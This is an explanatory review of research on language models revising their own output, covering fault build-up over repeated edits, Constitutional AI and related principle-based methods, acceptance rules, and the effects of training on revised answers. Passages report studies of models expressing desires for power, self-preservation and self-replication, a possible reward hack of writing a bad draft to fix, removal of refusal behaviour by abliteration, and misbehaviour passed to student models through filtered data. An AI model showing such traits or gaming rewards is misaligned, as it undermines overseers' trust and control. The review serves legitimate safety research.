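The damage usually came suddenly, after a model had returned a document almost intact several times. Losses of 10 points or more in a single round trip made up at least 80% of the total loss for every model, so a developer who checks only the first revision could easily miss the problem. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20.

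Python files were an exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned them almost unchanged. Ma and colleagues found many regressions in Python, but their requests changed what the programs had to do. These edits only rearranged files and put them back. The rates also can't be applied directly to self-refinement, where a model rewrites a short answer a few times without needing to split it up and reassemble it.

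*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary revision for one named criterion. Three models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. One of the instructions was to correct the grammar without changing the content. A student had argued that America may not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses it and no longer supports the conclusion. The model also added a point about production costs.

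The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay's argument and language. These comments may explain some of the added content, but an expert is unlikely to have asked for a reversed argument.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions by turning each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and usually in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found worrying shifts even when the request was only for grammar or minimal edits. An embedding also reflects word choice, however, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed. The individual examples are better evidence of changed arguments, but they don't show how often this happens. Each model revised each essay only once, so the experiment shows that a narrow request can add a fault but doesn't show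 that such faults build up over repeated revisions.

### Do newer models add fewer faults?

Repeated revision clearly brings in new faults in the document test. GPT-4o ended with a score of 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, ended with 71.5%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits with four models, even GPT 5.4 fell below 60%. Giving the models tools to edit files and run code lowered the final scores by about six points on average. The researchers used a basic set of tools, so a better-designed set might help.

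Weaker models mostly introduce faults by deleting content, while the strongest ones mostly keep it but make it inaccurate. The strongest models' faults may therefore be easier for a second model to catch, since the judges of medical notes noticed altered facts far more often than missing ones.

For code, the best evidence on newer models comes from *SWE-CI* by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026). They took 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, with an average of 233 days of development between the two versions, and had 20 models work from the older version towards the newer one. In each of up to 20 rounds, one copy of the model studied the failed tests and wrote at most five requirements, and another copy changed the code to meet them. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company on a measure of how many tests the code passed over time, and the models released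 in 2026 made the largest gains.

Even so, most models got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without a regression. Only two versions of Claude Opus managed more than half. This is a strict standard, because one broken test in any round counts against the whole project, even if the model repairs it later. Chen, Xu and colleagues also barred the models from running tests themselves. Programmers normally run tests as they work, and the rollback experiment suggests that letting the models do the same would have prevented some of the regressions.

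There is no such comparison over time for security or for the meaning of essays. Shukla and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and Abdulhai and colleagues used three small models of roughly the same generation. The newest models in any of these experiments date from early 2026, so today's leading models probably add fewer faults to code and documents than these figures suggest.

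## Do broader or more numerous principles widen the repair?

If a model mostly repairs what its instruction names, a broader instruction or a longer list of principles should make it repair more. In the Constitutional AI experiments of 2022, revision made harmful replies steadily safer, but the number of principles in the constitution made no significant difference. Most of the later evidence also comes from conversation, though many of the principles in that later work concern style more than harm. The evidence on when to reject a revision comes from formal mathematics.

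### What the 2022 scores can show

Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions. But in the samples they read, the first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones made only small improvements. They warned that the preference models used to compute these scores become less reliable when scores are high, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

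These results count against the idea that each revision fixes one flaw and leaves the rest, but they don't show that the choice of principles is unimportant. The program drew only one principle for each revision, so a longer list made the revisions more varied across thousands of prompts without giving the model more to look for in any one revision. Many of the 16 principles were also similar and covered harm in general, and if one principle already covers everything harmful, another like it adds little. Comparing a list of only narrow principles with a list of only broad ones would be more informative.

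The single harmlessness score also cannot show which harms remained. Helpfulness scores fell with each revision. The researchers wanted some of that fall, since a reply that explains how to shoplift can score as helpful, but the helpfulness score cannot separate the loss of dangerous advice from the loss of useful advice. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the whole procedure, including the training, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Attempts to draw harmful replies from the trained model succeeded 40.8% less often, but it too became less helpful.

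Using more principles did seem to help at a later stage, where a model compares two replies to produce training data. Bai and colleagues had the impression that drawing from 16 principles produced a more robust preference model than using the same principle every time.

### One general principle or several specific ones

A year later, another Anthropic team tried the opposite extreme, a constitution with a single idea. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could work out what counts as harmful from an instruction to do what is best for humanity. The models in this study judged answers but did not revise them.

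For comparison, the team wrote specific principles against five traits: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation, or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. One model wrote questions likely to bring out each trait, another wrote two answers to every question, and a third picked the better answer according to a principle. The team trained a preference model on these choices and tested it on multiple-choice questions, such as whether the assistant would say it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals.

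This preference model recognised the traits significantly better than one trained with the usual constitution, which deals with harms such as toxicity and illegal advice. So principles about ordinary harms did not fully cover these traits. The model trained on a principle about the good of humanity did almost as well as the one trained on specific principles. It was also better at detecting ordinary harm than a preference model that Anthropic trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness.

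Kundu and colleagues then trained an assistant with each kind of constitution. Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained on the general principle almost as harmless as the one trained on the usual list, and its answers expressed much less desire for power. However, the questions used with the general principle also dealt with problematic traits, so its breadth may not be the only reason. The team concluded that both kinds of principle are useful, because specific ones still give finer control over particular harms. Only their larger models could recognise many of the traits.

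A general principle leaves most of its meaning to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)*, a legal commentary on this research, points out that a model will interpret a phrase like "good for humanity" according to its training data. This may favour the views most common in that data, and developers may not notice before release.

### Scoring every principle before revising

Instead of drawing one principle or relying on a single broad one, a program can check an answer against the whole list. The *Reflect* team, based mainly at Duke University, built their method around this idea. The model first writes an answer with the entire constitution in its prompt. It then gives the answer a score from 1 to 5 for each principle. It goes on to critique and revise the answer only if

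$$\min_i s_i < 3$$

where sᵢ is the score for principle i. Because the rule uses the lowest score and not the average, eleven good scores cannot hide one bad one. The model also receives the scores when it revises, so it can concentrate on the principles it has served worst.

The team used 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke harmful replies. They deliberately wrote principles that ordinary training would not have covered, such as using gentle humour, adding events from American history, or considering the next seven generations. A violation therefore usually means the answer ignored an unusual request, not that it was dangerous. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-4.1, scored an answer 1 or 2 on a principle. The answers in the "before" column were written with the constitution already in the prompt.

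| Constitution | Model | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The largest gains usually came on the principles that the first answers had followed worst, partly because a score of 4.9 out of 5 has almost no room to rise. Average scores can understate these repairs. For GPT-4.1 mini with 12 principles, the average rose by only about 0.1 points, although violations fell by more than half. Fifty human raters agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with each other on whether an answer violated a principle.

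However, the judge scored only the listed principles, so it could miss other losses. In one published example, a student asks for more ways to take lecture notes, and Claude Haiku 3.5 explains four methods. It then gives itself a low score for local resources and revises. The new version recommends campus services, such as workshops or tutoring centres, under every heading, but it no longer tells the student to indent the points in an outline or to put the main topic in the centre of a mind map. The model's critique had included an instruction to keep the educational content. The revision also drops the answer's one historical remark, although history was on the list of principles.

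Models can repair more violations when they check every principle more thoroughly. One round of the team's adapted Self-Refine, which critiqued answers against all 12 principles, reduced GPT-4.1 mini's violations to 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect, but used about twice as much text. The long list of principles did not prevent the model from improving its answers, just as summaries improved when a model received feedback on three qualities at once.

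Revision may do harm when there is little to repair. With a constitution that covered only helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the first answers broke a principle in 0.27% of ratings. The rate was 0.20% after Reflect and 0.60% after one round of the adapted Self-Refine. These percentages correspond to 4, 3 and 9 violations in 1,500 ratings, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Training a model to consider new principles

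*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, a successor published in November 2026 by most of the same team, trains models to critique and revise their answers. In the first phase, a model learns the format from examples written mostly by GPT-4.1. In the second, it earns a reward when a judge prefers its revision to its own first draft. A model could exploit this by writing a bad draft and fixing it, so the judge also compares the draft with one from the untrained model. The training prompts use random combinations of principles from a pool of 125, and the main test uses 16 others not used in training.

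The team trained five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers better followed the principles. It preferred the trained model to the same model with the principles in its prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, and to an untrained model told to critique and revise in 66.8% to 86.9%. The judge may slightly overrate the trained models. In the comparisons that people also checked, it preferred the trained model 91.3% of the time, while a majority of raters did so 85.3% of the time.

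Part of the gain comes from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their answers, while the untrained ones revised between 21% and 99%. When the team counted only cases where both the trained and untrained models had revised, the two trained Olmo models' win rates fell to 55.0% and 58.6%, and their remaining lead could be due to chance. The other three trained models kept a clear lead. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long on average, but their win rates stayed much the same when the team compared only answers of limited length.

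The trained models had learned to follow new principles when someone supplied them, which is different from noticing a flaw that no principle covers. In a separate safety test that bears on this second ability, the team sent a trained model harmful requests without any principles. It complied 7.5% of the time, the same rate as before training.

### Criteria from earlier training

A model can also apply criteria that the instruction leaves out. When the Reflect researchers first ran Self-Refine with their unusual constitution, the feedback sometimes addressed qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of the listed principles. They think the model had probably learned these values in earlier training. They considered this drift a fault and rewrote the prompts to stop it. But it could help repair unnamed flaws, since a model asked to fix a slur might also object to a dangerous dose.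 The researchers don't report how often the drift occurred.

Replacing "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a short constitution had a similar effect. The answers became more combative, but the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Its average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5.

If earlier training supplies part of the repair, weakening the effects of that training should make revision less reliable. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They suppressed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests using abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's hidden states. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. For the critique, they used a broad request, asking the model whether its answer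 was "harmful, unethical, dangerous, or illegal" and inviting it to recommend a refusal.

The benefit depended on the model family. The two models based on Llama improved most, and one of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, removed all the harmful content in several of the six categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added warnings and kept the dangerous content, much as Mistral 7B had done with toxic phrases.

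Abliteration may have caused some of these differences. It hardly affected the Llama-based models on other tests, but Qwen 2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing. Qwen still identified unsafe behaviour fairly well in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models still had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it when they wrote a critique. Giving such models a broader list of harms is therefore not enough.

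### French criminal law as a constitution

*Statutory AI* took its principles from the French penal code. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorted each user's request into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person. The model under test then received the relevant articles, checked its own answer for possible violations, and revised it once.

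The team compared this with four rounds of Constitutional AI on 1,000 prompts written to get around safety training. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

| Model | Original answers | Constitutional AI | Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Statutory AI did better with all three models and took less than half the time. Gemini, as a second judge, gave higher figures after revision but ranked the methods in the same order.

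The legal articles may not account for all of the improvement. The revision request also ruled out anything that could "encourage harmful, unethical, or illegal actions", even in fiction, which is much broader than the five themes, while Constitutional AI relied only on whichever principles it happened to draw. The judges also gave each revision a score meant to reflect its usefulness, but the share of answers that passed is always exactly 100% minus the share judged harmful, so these scores provide no separate evidence that the answers stayed useful.

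The test used only prompts that fitted one of the themes. It left out the rest, including prompts about assisted murder, false historical events and sexually explicit content, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may miss such harms. The program also sorts the user's request, not the model's answer. The question about a missed warfarin tablet is harmless and would probably fit no theme, so the model would have no articles to apply to the dangerous dose in its answer. A second critic with an open-ended question, like the one that checked the radiology reports, would at least read the answer.

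### Rejecting a revision that lowers the score

None of these methods guarantees that a revision is better than the version it replaces. The Reflect team ran only one cycle of scoring and revision in their main experiments, so any violation introduced by the revision would have stayed in the final answer. A program can guard against this with an acceptance rule, which scores each revision and keeps the old version unless the new one scores higher.

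Zhang and colleagues used such a rule when they translated mathematics into Lean. In each round, several models produced new translations or revised the current best one. If x* is the best new candidate and J is the overall score, the next version is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x^{*} & \text{if } J(x^{*}) > J(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule prevents the score from ever falling, but individual parts of the score can fall. The table gives percentages for three of the six rounds on ProofNet.

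| Round | Overall score | Accepted by Lean | Logical preservation | Mathematical consistency | Formal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 72.0 | 57.8 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| 6 | 52.5 | 78.0 | 58.1 | 78.3 | 82.8 |

After the third round, the translations became less faithful to the original logic while the overall score kept rising. Anything Lean rejects scores close to zero, so the rule will replace a faithful but invalid translation with a valid but less faithful one. A human expert's ratings over these rounds also rose overall but fell for logical preservation.

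The invented warfarin scores show how the same thing could happen with a harmful answer. Suppose the overall score is the plain average of freedom from bias, medical safety and freedom from invented claims. The original answer scores 0.43. The revision that removes the slur but keeps the double dose and adds a false claim scores 0.47, so the rule accepts it. The rule also accepts the revision that drops the advice to ring the clinic, which scores 0.67.

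A stricter rule would accept a revision only if no individual score fell:

$$\text{score}_i(\text{new}) \ge \text{score}_i(\text{old}) \quad \text{for every quality } i$$

This rule would reject both of those revisions. It would still accept the five that remove the slur and leave the dose alone, because it blocks new damage but doesn't require every flaw to be repaired. It would also reject some good revisions, since judges are inconsistent and one of many scores will often drop by chance. Another option is to treat medical safety as Zhang and colleagues treat acceptance by Lean, so that an unsafe answer scores almost nothing however polite it is. All these rules protect only the qualities that someone has included in the score, as with the choice of the best acronym in Self-Refine.

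### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic published the principles and many of the prompts from its 2022 experiments, so other researchers can repeat them. It has released less detail about how it trains its current models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude and explained that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and answers and to rank possible answers. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude checks an answer against the whole document or only part of it, or how often faults remain in the answers it approves.

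OpenAI's 2024 paper *Deliberative Alignment* describes a related method. A model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety rules and reasons about them before answering. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains a model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. The original prompt contains detailed rules for the request's category of harm and brief rules for the others. This resembles the sorting step in Statutory AI, except that the model still sees a summary of the other categories. *Deliberative Alignment* measures how well models refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to get around the rules. It doesn't report how often an answer that follows the detailed rules for one category causes harm in another.

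## What does a model learn when revised answers become training targets?

A flaw that survives a revision can harm whoever reads that answer. If a developer then trains a model on the revised answer, which is then called a revised target, the flaw can also appear in the model's answers to other people. Many of the effects of training on revised targets can be derived from the mathematics of training. The experiments concern formatting, general answer quality, repeated phrases and preferences for animals. None of them tests whether a harm that the revision request didn't name passes from the revised targets into the trained model.

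### Copying every word of the revision

The simplest way to use a revision is imitation training, in which the model learns to reproduce the revised answer word for word. A program splits the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then checks how probable the model finds each token, given the user's question and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

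$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the revised answer, y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and θ is the model's adjustable weights. Some versions divide the sum by T, as *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does when training models to turn text into structured records. Either way, every token of the answer counts equally.

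The formula doesn't distinguish the words the revision was supposed to fix from the rest. If a revision of the warfarin answer removes the slur but keeps the double dose, training on it raises the probability of "take two tablets" as well as that of the new, polite wording. The push is weaker for words the model already expects. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets about a fifth of the push of a token with a probability of 0.5. So if the model already tends to recommend the double dose, training on this answer may not strengthen that tendency much, but nothing in the loss reduces it.

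The average training loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer as often as it occurs in the training data. The share of targets with a flaw is therefore a reasonable first guess at how often the trained model's answers will have that flaw.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers, of which 600 have the named flaw and 300 have an unnamed one. Revision removes 90% of the named flaws and 10% of the unnamed ones. These numbers are invented. The last row of the table also assumes that the two flaws occur and are repaired independently of each other.

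| | Original answers | Revised targets |
|---|---|---|
| With the named flaw | 600 | 60 |
| With the unnamed flaw | 300 | 270 |
| With neither | 280 | 686 |

The targets are much better than the originals. A model that matched them exactly would show the named flaw in only 6% of its answers, but it would still show the unnamed flaw in 27%. Among answers with any flaw, the share with the unnamed flaw rises from 42% in the originals to 86% in the targets.

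Checking the targets for the named flaw before training wouldn't make the unnamed flaw less common. If the developer discards the 60 answers that still have the named flaw, about 27% of the remaining 940 have the unnamed flaw, the same share as before the check. If revision also adds the unnamed flaw to 5% of the 700 answers that were free of it, 305 of the 1,000 revised answers have it before any are discarded, slightly more than the 300 at the start.

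The 27% is an average over all questions, and what the trained model learns depends on where the flawed answers are. If they are spread evenly, a program that always picks the model's most probable words might avoid the flaw almost entirely. But if nearly every answer about medicines has the flaw, the trained model will probably repeat it nearly every time someone asks about a medicine.

### Comparing the revision with the original

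A developer can also keep the original answer and train the model to prefer the revision to it. A common method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO. For one pair of answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

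Here y_w is the revision, which is the preferred answer, and y_l is the original, which is the rejected one. π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, so g(y) measures how much more probable answer y has become during training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the revision becomes more probable relative to the original. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step follows the direction that makes the revision more probable minus the direction that makes the original more probable.

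From this one can derive what happens to a flaw that both answers share. The result is a derivation and not an experimental finding. Divide each answer into an opening a that both share, a middle part that the revision changed from b to b′, and an ending c that both share. Then

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \big[\log \pi_\theta(b' \mid x, a) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x, a)\big] + \big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, a, b') - \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, a, b)\big]$$

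The opening cancels because its probability is the same in both answers, so training does not directly make a flaw there more or less likely. The ending cancels only approximately, because the same words follow different text in each answer. If changing b to b′ barely affects how the model predicts the ending, the second bracket contributes almost nothing.

In the warfarin answer, the dose comes after the slur, so it is in the ending, where the update doesn't fully cancel. The remaining update makes "take two tablets" a little more probable after the polite wording and a little less probable after the slur. Since the trained model will mostly use the polite wording, this could slightly favour the dangerous advice. Fodeh and colleagues describe a related weakness of DPO. When two answers differ in only a few tokens, much of the update can go to tokens that don't matter for the comparison.

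The derivation assumes that the revision leaves the flawed words unchanged and that the words it does change have little influence on them. It also assumes that training on other text doesn't affect the flaw indirectly. This last assumption is the least safe, since reducing one social bias in a model has sometimes changed others, for better or worse.

The cancellation is easier to see in a model that ignores word order. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses DPO for a toy model that only counts words. When two answers are the same length, training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a word that occurs equally often in both, wherever it appears. Training shifts probability towards texts made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred answer. So in this toy model, good advice that both answers share gets no more protection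 than bad advice they share.

In the example of 1,000 answers, both the original and the revision have the unnamed flaw in 270 pairs, and these pairs would mostly neither teach the flaw nor remove it. The revision repaired the flaw in another 30 pairs, which would teach the model to avoid it. But if revision also added the flaw to 35 answers, those pairs would teach the model to prefer it.

Training on preference pairs is riskier than imitation training when a revision deletes something useful. Suppose the revision removes the slur but also drops the advice to ring the clinic. A model that imitates the revision isn't trained to give that advice, but in a preference pair the advice appears only in the rejected answer, so training makes the model less likely to give it.

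The effect of training also depends on how often the model showed the unnamed flaw beforehand. If that rate was 5%, imitating the targets would pull it up towards 27%, whereas training on pairs that share the flaw would leave it near 5%. If the rate was 60%, imitation would help more.

### Tests with headings and general answer quality

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this derivation. They trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with a known number of bold-headed sections, then counted the sections in its new answers. Before training, it averaged 5.9 sections per answer.

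| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 3 sections | 6.1 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 sections | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 sections | 1.1 |

The model's usual number of sections barely changed when both answers in a pair had three, as the derivation predicts. It moved towards three when the model imitated answers with three sections. But imitation was inexact, and the model trained on answers with nine sections wrote far more than nine, so the 27% in the worked example could also be too low or too high.

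The most worrying result for anyone who trains on revisions came from pairs in which one answer had three sections and the other had two. The model trained on these pairs turned almost every word into a heading. Training might similarly amplify a small change that revisions make repeatedly, such as adding a caveat or losing a detail. But section count is a very simple feature that differed in the same direction in every pair, and most side effects of revision are less regular.

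Training on actual revisions gave mixed results. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to about 32,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained Llama to prefer the improved versions. For comparison, they made pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer from scratch. The table shows the change in score on a test of difficult questions at the best point in training.

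| Preferred answers | Ordinary DPO | The team's variant of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Small revisions of the model's answers | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| New answers from scratch | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Both sets of preferred answers came from the same strong model, so its ability alone can't explain the gap. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the gap to irrelevant differences between the two answers being compared. This kind of training uses any difference to lower the loss, and a small revision contains fewer irrelevant ones.

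Revised pairs still contain some unintended differences. The revision instructions asked for better clarity, correctness and engagement. In the published example, the original answer counts two Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the number to three. It also adds that Paris is an "iconic" culinary capital, which the table doesn't mention. The model learns to prefer both changes. After ordinary DPO on the revised pairs, the model's answers were also 966 characters longer on average, although the instructions didn't ask for length. Some of that increase probably comes from preference training in general, because training on pairs that a judge had chosen from the model's own answers added 341 characters.

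The cancellation argument also doesn't cover answers outside the pair. DPO only has to widen the gap between two answers, and it can do this while making both less probable, so that some third answer becomes more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" and often found that "Yes" became much more probable. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

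The preferred answer tended to lose probability when the model represented the two answers in similar ways. Razin and colleagues could identify the harmful pairs with a score based on the model's hidden states, but not by counting shared words. A light revision is therefore not necessarily at risk just because it shares most of its words with the original. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the fall in refusals. A developer who trains on revised pairs would therefore need to check how the model represents them, not only compare the texts.

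### The training data in Constitutional AI

The first stage of Constitutional AI trained a model to imitate revised answers. Bai and colleagues started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt and revised its answer four times, producing 731,324 revisions. To keep the new model useful, they added 135,296 ordinary requests, each with two answers from the helpful model. They then trained the new model on the mixture for one pass.

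The program applied the constitution only to the provocative prompts, so nobody revised the answers to ordinary requests. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question, such as one about a missed warfarin tablet, would most likely have entered the training data without any critique, even if the constitution had covered every possible harm.

The learner was a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant, so it had to learn most of its manner of answering from these examples. By imitating them, it could acquire faults that remained in the helpful model's answers and that it had previously lacked, whereas under the pair method such faults would mostly have cancelled out.

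The paper is inconsistent about which revisions the researchers trained on. Its overview says they used "the final revised responses", but the method section says they used revisions "from all revisional steps", and a later passage describes models trained on everything up to and including a given revision. Since two of the three passages agree, the researchers probably trained on revisions from every step.

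The choice affects how many weakly revised answers reach the learner. Six of the 16 principles are narrow, so if the learner gets only fourth revisions, about 2% of its revised targets have been through nothing but narrow principles. If it gets all four revisions, the share is the average over the four rounds:

$$\frac{0.375 + 0.375^2 + 0.375^3 + 0.375^4}{4} \approx 0.147$$

That is about 15%, or about 107,500 answers instead of about 3,600. Using every revision also has an advantage. In the shoplifting sample, the fourth revision deleted the statement that theft is illegal, so a model given only final versions would never have been trained on that statement.

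Crowdworkers judged the trained model more harmless than the helpful model but less harmless than a model trained on people's judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues used the trained model as a starting point for a second stage, reinforcement learning from a model's judgements.

### Emojis in the revisions and loops in the model

In Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B, the model apparently picked up an unwanted feature of the revised answers. Zhang trained it on 10,000 revised conversations and then on 5,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4o had compared for harmlessness. The trained model was safer, but at the end of some answers it kept repeating a wish that the user have a great day, with a smiley each time.

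The average helpfulness score fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in the second turn of a conversation, where the score dropped by one point, compared with about 0.2 in the first.

Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions in the training data. The principles dealt with harm, so they did not call for critiques of the emojis. Zhang concluded that the model had learned the repetition along with the safer content, and had extended it from emojis to whole sentences. This is consistent with the imitation loss, which treats an emoji like any other token. But Zhang did not test this explanation by training a second model on the same data without the emojis. The repetition also appeared in the model's output only after the training on pairs, which may have contributed.

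Zhang later cleaned the data in a student project at Stanford, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini edited about 22,000 answers, first the revisions and then the pairs. It removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings, under strict instructions not to change the meaning or soften any refusal.

Training on the cleaned data went smoothly. During the second stage, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the better answer rose from 31.6% to 67.6%. But Zhang had not yet tested the finished model for loops, harmful replies or helpfulness, and steady training figures can't show that the loops are gone. The project also had no comparison run on uncleaned data.

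The cleaning step is also a revision with a narrow criterion. Its instructions were to remove repetition and stray symbols without changing the meaning, so it would have left a wrong dose uncorrected. That restriction was sensible for Zhang's purpose, because changing the content could have made safe and unsafe answers less distinct.

### Traits that pass through content filters

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait that, unlike a repeated emoji, readers can't find in the text by looking for it. They called this effect subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before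 this training. In another version, the teacher had been trained to behave badly in many ways. Its student also picked up bad behaviour from numbers, even though the researchers had removed those with sinister associations.

Paraphrasing is closer to revision than writing numbers is. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals without changing their meaning. They kept only paraphrases that a judge scored above 0.95 for fidelity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and filtered out any with telltale words. A student model then learned from the remaining paraphrases. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano. For comparison, another student learned from paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal.

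| Teacher's favourite | Effect on the student, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | +2.6 |
| Wolf | +2.1 |

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The effect was about the same, at +18.1 points for dolphins and +12.8 for eagles. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher produced no significant change, so exposure to text about dolphins did not explain the effect.

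A second judge would have rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. A manual check of those it flagged found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult in 0.3% of accepted paraphrases. No person checked a general sample, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. But the preference still passed through filters much stricter than most developers would use.

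The trait that arrives is not always the one the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite city, animal or colour and measured how the student's answers changed for all 30 options in the category. If z is the teacher's trait and z′ is a possible answer, the transfer is

$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

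This is the average gain in the answer's log-probability over ten questions q, such as "What's your favorite color?" In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other option gained more than the one the teacher preferred, often a closely related one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the log-probability of green more than that of emerald.

The results are less random than that figure suggests. The teacher's trait came first among 30 options in nearly 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected if it made no difference. In practice, a developer who tests for the teacher's exact fault may miss a related one in the student.

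The effect depends heavily on the set-up. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B, where one student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often, not more. In the Qwen data that the researchers examined most closely, a simple classifier could hardly tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

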